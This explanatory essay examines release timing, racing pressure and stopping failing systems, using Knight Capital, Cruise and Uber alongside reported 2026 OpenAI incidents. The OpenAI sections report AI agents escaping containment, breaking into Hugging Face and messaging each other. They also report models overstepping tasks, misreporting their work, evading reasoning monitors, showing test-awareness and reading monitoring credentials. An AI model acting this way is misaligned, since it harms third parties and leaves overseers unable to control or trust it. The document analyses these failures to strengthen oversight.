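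Over 30 years, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in any combination studied. At best, the two policies led to about the same number of deaths, and at worst, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over 15 years, early release also usually led to fewer deaths, but the differences were smaller.

Little of this benefit comes from the first cars. If a tenth of all American driving in 2013 had moved to cars that were 10 per cent safer, about 330 fewer people would have died, or 1 per cent of that year's road deaths. Most of the lives are saved later, once many people own much safer cars. The result therefore depends on the experience gained from selling imperfect cars leading to better ones sooner. If engineers could learn as much from simulation and supervised test fleets, the case for early sale would be much weaker.

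The policy also requires someone to know that the cars are 10 per cent safer. Showing a 10 per cent reduction in deaths would take more than 20 billion miles of driving, by the same kind of calculation that gave 275 million miles for matching human drivers. Without that evidence, a regulator who means to allow only cars that are 10 per cent safer could easily approve cars that are 10 per cent more dangerous.

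A bad crash can also stop a company's learning. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its cars on the road, so one company's crash need not end the industry's progress.

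The argument for releasing self-driving cars early does not apply well to systems whose worst failure would be very large. Even bad self-driving cars kill people a few at a time, and engineers can correct them between crashes. The argument also relies on the death toll from human driving, which makes the harm from each month of delay known. Most new AI models replace something less deadly than human drivers, often the same company's previous model.

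### Why rivals release too early

Companies may know all this and still release too soon because each worries that the others will release first. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its progress is its skill minus *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the most progress wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

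Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its chance of avoiding disaster, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. It will do so if that chance of a safe win is better than its payoff from losing, *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The condition *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*) simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/*e* to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, the chance falls to 60 per cent, and if *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be perfectly safe.

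More teams increase the danger, since the leader's margin over the next team tends to shrink. Less obviously, information can also increase it. Suppose skills range from 0 to 0.6 and enmity is complete. Two teams that know nobody's skill, including their own, both choose a safety level of 0.3. If all skills are public, the average lead is 0.2, so the average safety level falls to 0.2. With five teams, the safety level is 0.12 when skills are unknown and averages 0.10 when they are public. Danger falls when skill matters more than cutting corners, because leads are then wider.

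The teams in this model know the exact risk and race once for one prize, while AI companies guess at the risk and release something every few weeks. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) comes closer to the companies' situation by having two firms choose a release date. Quality improves with development time, by smaller and smaller amounts, and the harm to society falls as quality rises. The first firm to release gets more than half of the market, and profits are worth less the later they come.

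A firm without competitors would wait to release until its product's value was growing no faster than the rate at which it discounts future profits. A firm with a competitor can't wait that long, because the competitor could release a moment earlier and take the larger share. The table uses Qi's sample equations with invented settings, in which each firm closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap to perfect quality every year and discounts profits at 10 per cent a year.

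| Share of the first firm to release | Earliest release | Quality (perfect = 1) | Harm (untested start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No competitor | 29 months | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 60 per cent | 9 months | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 70 per cent | 5 months | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The payoffs don't support Qi's conclusion that both firms release at the early date. If the first firm to release gets a 60 per cent share, two firms that released together after nine months would earn about 0.24 each, in the model's units, while a firm that let its competitor go first and waited until month 29 would earn 0.29. It is more plausible that one firm releases early and the other late, in which case the early release still causes the harm.

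Qi also compares remedies. A minimum quality standard works well because no firm gains by finishing early if it can't release, but the standard is hard to write. Qi notes that the European Union's technical standards for AI have been late, and that firms can release first in places that have no standards.

Qi argues that a compulsory waiting period backfires. A firm has to freeze its model when it announces that it is ready, so firms will announce earlier and release worse models. But a waiting period that is the same for both firms reduces every payoff in the same proportion, so each firm would announce on the same date as before and release the same model later. In the equations, both firms also always know exactly how good their models are, which leaves out the main reason for a review, that it might find a fault.

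### What the laboratories promise

Both race models suggest that a company will be under the most pressure to relax its release conditions when a rival is about to release. Some AI companies' policies address this situation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

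The argument for such a clause is that waiting avoids less harm, *p* × *f* × *H* in the formula, if somebody else is going to cause the harm anyway. This is sound only where the two harms are the same. If a rival's model already helps criminals break into hospitals, a second model with different weaknesses can still add victims. The clause also weakens the condition for everybody. If two companies both have such a clause, a careless release by one allows the other to lower its standards, and the first can then use those lower standards to justify its own.

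As Qi describes it, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause the scaling of its models or delay their release when its safety measures fell behind their abilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. A team in the race model reasons the same way, and the reasoning may well be correct for one company on its own. But Qi also finds that voluntary promises can hold firms back when everybody can see them and detect a breach. The public promise to pause was one of the few that outsiders could have checked.

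By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the leading companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the idea. American companies have mostly had to agree on this among themselves. After a White House meeting on 29 September, executives said they had committed to internal controls and outside analysts instead of government rules, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

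### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had already slowed one release that summer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model reached the critical level. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI says it had significantly strengthened its protections.

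The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before the release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and warned that the model might have noticed it was in a simulation.

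The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. OpenAI announced on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, that it would not release the model on schedule. The model sometimes acted without asking the user's permission and turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. It also misreported, more often than its predecessor, what it had and hadn't done, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

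Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, she describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up or taking an easy answer when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, but the persistence users wanted may have come with overstepping the task.

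This looks much like a well-made release decision. OpenAI had a standard, a named executive explained the failure to meet it, and the company postponed the release. But OpenAI has not published the standard as a number, so outsiders can't tell whether it was set before the results came in. It is also unclear from Jain's statements whether she could have refused the release on her own.

The decision was also easier than some others because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers lost only the difference between two versions. The timing made a release awkward too, since OpenAI had apologised that same Monday for its agents' intrusion into Australian government websites and had stopped training its most capable models after a separate incident in September. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's conditions for resuming were test environments strong enough to contain the models and live monitoring.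 The cancellation was not a general halt to new products, however. The next day OpenAI (2026) added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card, its published safety report, about "dots", always-on agents that run on that model.

OpenAI kept the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, between two and a half and seven weeks after the cancelled model was due. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training, with the models cut off from the internet. It also describes a "heated battle" with Anthropic, which was days away from its stock-market debut.

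The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to OpenAI's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Misleading reports were one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer fault could be much milder, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for accepting it. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the model met OpenAI's standard or OpenAI lowered it, a distinction that mattered with the shuttle's O-rings. In some tests the model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from a more test-aware model mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

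### Robinson and "iterative deployment"

Days after the cancellation, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. In three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response.

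In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson says that trial and error worked well for chatbots. Agents act in the world, so they need far more rigour and redundancy. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his warning that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which he says grow more serious as the models become more capable. He wants "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

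OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson said in a statement carried by The Indian Express. GPT-6.1 Astra is an example. The company has also long argued that it learns things from real use that no laboratory test will show, and that gradual releases give society time to adapt. The GPT-4o episode supports both sides, since real use revealed the flattery within days but also exposed users to it.

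OpenAI's approach works in cases like the insulin pump, where a limited release was the best plan because the fault would appear early, do limited damage and stop when somebody withdrew the pump. A chatbot's rude or false answers usually meet those conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's computers may not meet them, since the people harmed aren't customers and OpenAI can't undo a theft by restoring an earlier model.

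Holding back a release also doesn't prevent harm that happens before it, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. ITPro points out that most of the recent incidents came from OpenAI's internal testing, not customers' use. For systems like these, a release condition has to apply already to the first run in which the model can reach anything outside the company's control. OpenAI's conditions for resuming training come closer to this than its bar for GPT-6.1 Astra did.

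Robinson proposes running AI companies more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of checks that one person's error can't cause a disaster. Layers alone are not enough, since NASA had four levels of formal review before every shuttle flight, and Challenger passed all four because the lowest level did not report its doubts to the levels above. Regulators could also require AI companies to show that their systems are safe, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, although the 737 MAX shows that regulators can apply that rule badly.

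He also asks for new science before companies build significantly more capable systems, so they can be confident that models will make safe choices when nobody is watching. As a release condition, this is much stricter than any AI company's present policy, because no known test can show how a model behaves unobserved. A company that adopted it alone would have to stay at its current level of capability until somebody invented such a test, while its rivals kept releasing new models.

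## Acting on early warnings and stopping the system

A release condition covers only the faults somebody thought to test for. When another fault gets through, the harm depends on how long the system keeps running. If the system does harm at a steady rate, the total is that rate multiplied by the time people take to notice the problem, decide to stop the system and stop it. A company can shorten each of these steps before release, but it can do little about them once an accident has begun.

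Alerts need to reach somebody who is allowed to stop the system. The system should also halt automatically when it exceeds a set limit, because some harm happens faster than people can react. Staff need to have practised stopping it. The company also has to be ready to tell regulators and victims what happened, since they can't protect anybody from a danger they don't know about.

An early warning is an anomaly, alert or objection that precedes serious harm. Examples include the blown fuses on the Therac-20 and Boisjoly's letter about the shuttle's O-rings. People usually get the warning in time but don't act on it.

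### Knight Capital's new code

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges without a person approving them. On 1 August 2012 it sent millions of orders that nobody wanted. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

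The New York Stock Exchange had set 1 August as the opening date for a programme for small investors' orders. The SEC had approved the programme only on 3 July. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on a server with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

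Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Staged installation is a good precaution, but somebody has to check each stage, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

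At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff about SMARS, with the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these e-mails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The wording also sounded reassuring. Still, an engineer who knew that Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier might have asked why it appeared in an error about SMARS.

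When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg for 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders long after those 212 had been filled. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. The prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10 per cent, and Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

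Knight lost more than $460 million. The loss brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

### Why nobody stopped the router

Senior staff saw something wrong as soon as the market opened. A huge position was building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen sent no alerts, didn't show each account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

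Knight had given that account a $2 million limit but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions built up evenly over the 45 minutes, the account passed its limit in less than a second. A limit that low might also halt trading on ordinary days, but an enforced limit of $200 million would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds. If the loss grew in proportion to the positions, it would then have been roughly $14 million.

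Knight knew how to build such a limit, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses grew too large. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, a check that would have exposed the fault whatever its cause. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but didn't pass this on to SMARS.

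That left the technicians, who tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is a standard first response to a bad release, and it makes sense if the new code is to blame. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg now started on those servers too. Rehearsing the rollback with test orders on a copy of the system would probably have shown that the old version was dangerous.

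Knight's technology staff could have disconnected SMARS from the market without diagnosing the fault, but the SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to do so. Without a rule, anyone who disconnected it would have been cutting off real customers based on a guess, on the first day of a new programme.

Knight had also had a warning the previous October. After a weekend disaster drill, one of its trading desks kept using the drill's test data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It limited that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a line to the drill's checklist. These changes fixed only the fault Knight had seen, and the SEC thought the company should have asked whether any of its systems could send mistaken orders.

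### Warnings at OpenAI, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. People inside OpenAI had received warnings well before that.

In a New York Times story reprinted by DT Next, two OpenAI employees said they had e-mailed top executives months earlier because they thought the newest models were not being monitored properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said no extra security measures followed. The Times saw messages recording their concerns. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognises that it needs to move faster on security.

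Other warnings came from the tests. The dates below are from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
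| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed a shared internal service, and responders found that somebody had taken control of it | Took the service offline, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
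| 19–20 July | A security alert led investigators to the agents | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until about a week after the main intrusion, and Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

Unlike Knight's e-mails, the alert of 27 June reached people who read it and traced it to the right test. OpenAI hasn't explained why they let the test continue. It has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests the staff on duty had little guidance. The leaders who handled the July crash didn't know how significant the agents' messages to each other were, although another team had seen some of them in May. If all teams had shared one log of such incidents, someone might have connected the two observations.

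Stopping one test would have been cheap compared with the incident that followed. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the incident. Suppose halting the test in June would have cost $100,000 in delay and wasted computing. Even at the lower figure, and ignoring the damage to Hugging Face, a 2.5 per cent chance of a break-in would have justified the halt. On-call staff can't estimate that chance during an investigation, so somebody should do this calculation beforehand and turn it into a rule.

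The restart on 7 July resembles Knight's response to its bad drill. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found, but within about a day the agents had found another way out. A restart needs its own release condition. In this case, the condition might have required staff to explain why the agents were trying to get out and to watch the first runs closely.

OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misconduct. It covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. The two employees had complained about this kind of gap. The company now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But its engineers improved that monitoring after studying the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight, as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash did.

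Monitoring also has to be independent of the system it watches, because an agent that can access its own monitoring may be able to stop the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

### A model with no release date

OpenAI says the model behind most of the break-in was a research prototype it never intended to release. This weakens the deadline explanation, because whatever the executives told their employees about releasing models on time, this model had no release date to meet.

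A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the intrusion, and OpenAI did release that one. So the simple explanation could still account for a smaller part of what happened.

Deadlines may also have contributed less directly. If executives put off better monitoring to keep products on schedule, research models tested in the same environment would have gone unwatched too. This explanation fits the reported e-mails, but nobody has published evidence that a schedule influenced the decision of 27 June or the restart of 7 July. OpenAI blames gaps in its safeguards, faults in how it trained the models, and weak procedures for escalating concerns.

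Outsiders can check little of this, because the evidence about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI and from anonymous employees. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### Ten days to stop, two weeks of pause

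Even after OpenAI understood what had happened, it needed time to stop the models everywhere. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, somebody found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

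A drill would have shown how long it takes to stop the system and whether anyone had a complete list of running copies. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests across the company by type of agent, test or workload.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The company told reporters that it was not reacting specifically to Hugging Face, since Astra's hacking abilities were another reason for the pause. The pause delayed products that already had launch plans, so OpenAI could let a schedule slip once it judged the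 risk serious.

OpenAI's new monitoring is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop to those who want to continue. Thiokol's engineers needed a similar rule on the night before the Challenger launch. Such a rule would probably have stopped the June test, because responders would have struggled to show that a genuine alert was false.

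But the two half-hours add up to an hour, which is longer than Knight's whole accident. An hour may be tolerable when an intrusion takes days, but it is far too long for a trading program and may become too long for agents as they get faster. OpenAI says it is working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, and eventually on fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. The main difficulty is false alarms, because responders may start clearing alerts out of habit, as the Therac-25's operators did when they pressed the key to proceed.

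The new measures soon failed in practice. On 20 September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, and the kill switch, a control meant to shut it down at once, failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, days before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A kill switch can have faults like any other piece of engineering, so a team needs to test it on the system it is supposed to stop.

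### Cruise's car stops and moves again

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. A Nissan with a human driver struck the woman first and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi then hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

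One-twentieth of a second later, the vehicle started moving again. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped only when it detected a wheel slipping. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The car had requested help from the remote staff Cruise employed in Arizona for such situations. They were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Waiting for them would have blocked a lane for a few more seconds. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) suggests that the company may have programmed the quick departure because the public and city officials had criticised its cars for blocking streets. The investigators' published report does not include this explanation.

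Designers therefore have to decide what state a system should be in after it stops, and what must happen before it may leave that state. Standing still is usually right for a car that has just hit somebody, but disconnecting the router would still have left Knight with unwanted shares to sell. The Ethiopian pilots who switched off the 737 MAX's electric trim still had to hold up a nose-heavy aircraft.

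Cruise didn't stop its fleet either. Its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. The cars kept driving in California for another three weeks, until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended their permits. Koopman thinks a voluntary halt might have given Cruise more credibility with regulators. It would also have given the engineers time to find out whether other cars would do the same.

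### What Cruise told its regulators

The people at the scene knew most of the facts that night. A contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. But Cruise at first classed the collision as minor and took two hours to upgrade it. Staff soon abandoned the company's written plan for serious incidents as "too manually intensive". Nobody at Cruise appears to have called the emergency services, though a bystander did so two minutes after the crash.

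The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what followed, and Cruise (2024) released its report. Early news stories had wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision, and senior managers spent the night trying to correct them. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met officials later that day.

Cruise planned to play the full video in those meetings and let it "speak for itself". In three of them, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging. City officials did see the whole video and discussed the dragging with the company. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, received a full copy that day, but Cruise omitted the dragging from its written report to the agency and from a second report ten days after the crash. Journalists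 saw a version that ended before the dragging began.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm was working for Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and it didn't interview the regulators.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine in return for a deferred prosecution. A company may accept such terms to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't settle what each employee intended. Whatever they intended, regulators went days after the crash without the fact that mattered most for deciding whether the cars were safe to leave on the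 road.

Koopman argues that the poor disclosure, more than the crash, forced Cruise to shut down its operations. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. Koopman recommends bringing in a communications specialist with no stake in the company's version of events. A more basic precaution is to have the engineers who reconstructed the accident check the written report before the company sends it. NHTSA explicitly asked for "post-crash details" on its form, and any engineer who had seen the full video could have supplied them.

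OpenAI was faster. It told Hugging Face the day it found the connection, told the public the next day, and published its technical report about five weeks later. But Forlini points out that the report left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. The employees' warnings became public only in late September, when Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) and other outlets carried the Times story.

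Much of this disclosure may have been voluntary. European rules might not cover a model that a company uses only internally, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If they don't, a regulator relying on them could learn of the next such break-in only if the company or its victim chooses to announce it.

### Preparing the stop before release

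The table lists what each stop needed and what the company lacked.

| Stop | What it needed | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnecting Knight's router | A limit that blocked orders, or a rule on when to disconnect | Both, although Knight used automatic limits elsewhere |
| Halting OpenAI's test on 27 June | A rule on which behaviour ends a test | Clear criteria and a shared record of earlier signs |
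| Shutting down OpenAI's research models | A list of running copies and one command to stop them | Tools to find and stop them all at once |
| Keeping Cruise's car still | An instruction to wait for a person after any collision | The wait, although remote staff were seconds away |
| Halting Cruise's fleet | Somebody with authority and no stake in expansion | A rule that a serious injury stops the fleet |

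Most of these measures take little work to prepare, but they are easy to postpone because the product works just as well in a demonstration without them. A team that is behind schedule can skip the shutdown drill, and nobody will notice until something goes wrong. The drill should therefore be a condition of release. For example, the staff on duty might have to stop the final version within two minutes on an unannounced day, then restart it safely.

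The drill should test the warning before the stop button. Someone can send a false alert through the normal channel and time how long it takes to reach a person who can act. At Knight, a test message to the group that received the 97 e-mails would have shown that nobody was reading them. The person the alert reaches should be able to stop the system alone, and the company should promise in advance not to punish an honest mistake. Otherwise staff will try to be certain before they stop it, as Knight's technicians did while the company lost about $10 million a minute.

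The automatic limit should measure something simple that the system can't alter, such as money spent, records deleted or connections made to outside addresses. Like the limits on agents that could delete databases, it should run outside the program it controls. The team can choose the threshold by logging what the limit would have stopped on ordinary days.

If the drill hasn't worked by the release date, the team can start small. Knight could have asked a few customers to send a handful of orders through the new programme on the first morning, with one technician watching each server. The exchange set the programme's opening date, but nothing in the SEC's account suggests that Knight had to send all its eligible orders through it at 9:30.

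## Judging whether the deadline caused the failure

Knight Capital had to be ready by a fixed date and had no second technician check its servers, but this doesn't show that the deadline was the reason for the missing check. Knight's written procedures didn't require one on any other day either. Anyone who blames an accident on haste has to show how the deadline led to the harm, and several steps in that explanation could be wrong.

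### The four questions

1. Was there a date with a penalty? Contracts, launch calendars and messages about what will happen if the team is late are good evidence. A target that a team can miss at no cost puts little pressure on anyone.
2. Which safeguard did somebody drop, and was the date the reason? Ideally the investigator finds a plan that includes the safeguard, a later plan that omits it, and a written explanation. Timing proves little, because on a project with one deadline every decision comes before it.
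3. Would that safeguard have stopped this accident? Engineers can often find out by re-enacting or simulating the accident. The safeguard has to fit the accident, though. The independent turntable check that three parties requested for the Therac-25 might not have prevented the Tyler overdoses.
4. Would more time have restored it? An unfinished task in the plan, or a request for another week, suggests that it would. A slower project would probably also lack a safeguard that nobody had thought of or that managers considered too expensive.

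The deadline caused the accident by a given route only if every link in that route holds, so the probabilities of the links multiply. An investigator who is 80 per cent sure of each of four links, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent sure that all four hold (0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.41). This is the chance that the accident would not have happened without the deadline. A deadline can also make accidents more likely without being necessary for any particular one, and nobody can measure that effect from a single case.

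### Tempe, link by link

The NTSB's explanation of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe does not include a deadline. The agency names the operator's distraction as the probable cause and lists three failings at Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and too little protection against complacency. It attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors are Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.

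The date comes from interviews by Business Insider, which reported that managers had planned a ride for the new chief executive in about April 2018. They feared that he might close the division, so missing the date carried a penalty, although they had chosen the month themselves and could presumably have moved it. The NTSB completed its report in November 2019, after those interviews, and did not name the ride as a factor. That omission is weak evidence against a deadline, because a hurried company may well neglect risk assessment and supervision, although a careless company with plenty of time may do the same.

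Uber had given up three safeguards. Nobody has linked the loss of Volvo's emergency braking to the demonstration ride for Uber's chief executive. Cutting the second operator suggests that Uber was hurrying to collect miles, but not that it was trying to meet a particular date. The deadline is most likely to have influenced the third change, the decision to stop the car from braking hard on its own. Engineers announced it two days after the document about "bad experiences" in the demonstration. They said the reason was safety, and only press reports mention a wish to impress the chief executive.

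Volvo's automatic braking, hard braking by Uber's software, or a second operator might each have saved Elaine Herzberg. The evidence is best for Volvo's braking, which the company simulated, and fairly good for hard braking, which an investigator can check using the recorded speeds. Nobody can simulate how a second operator would have affected the first one's attention.

More time would have helped least with the second operator, whom Uber could have put back within days by running fewer cars. Getting Volvo's braking to work alongside Uber's own software did take time, and Uber had done it nine months after the crash. But no published plan shows that anyone was working on this before the crash, so extra months would have helped only if somebody had decided to use them for it. Hard braking falls between these two cases. Better software would have produced fewer false alarms, and Uber was already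 trying to improve it.

None of the three safeguards has strong evidence at every link between the deadline and the failure. For hard braking, an investigator might estimate the probabilities of the links at 90, 50, 60 and 70 per cent, which multiply to about 19 per cent. These figures are guesses, and the one for Uber's motive matters most because it is the hardest estimate to improve. Haste could also have caused harm through the lack of a second operator, so the total should be somewhat higher. On this evidence, the coming demonstration may have contributed to the failure, but Uber's weak safety management would have been dangerous even without it.

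### The other cases

In this table, "found" means official investigators, or researchers working from the records, reached the conclusion. "Reported" means journalists did, and "alleged" means somebody involved or an outside critic says so. "Absent" means no published evidence supports the link.

| Case | Date with a penalty | Safeguard dropped because of it | Safeguard would have stopped the harm | More time would have restored it |
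| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger, 1986 | Found | Found: managers overrode the advice to wait | Found | Found: the joint would have warmed |
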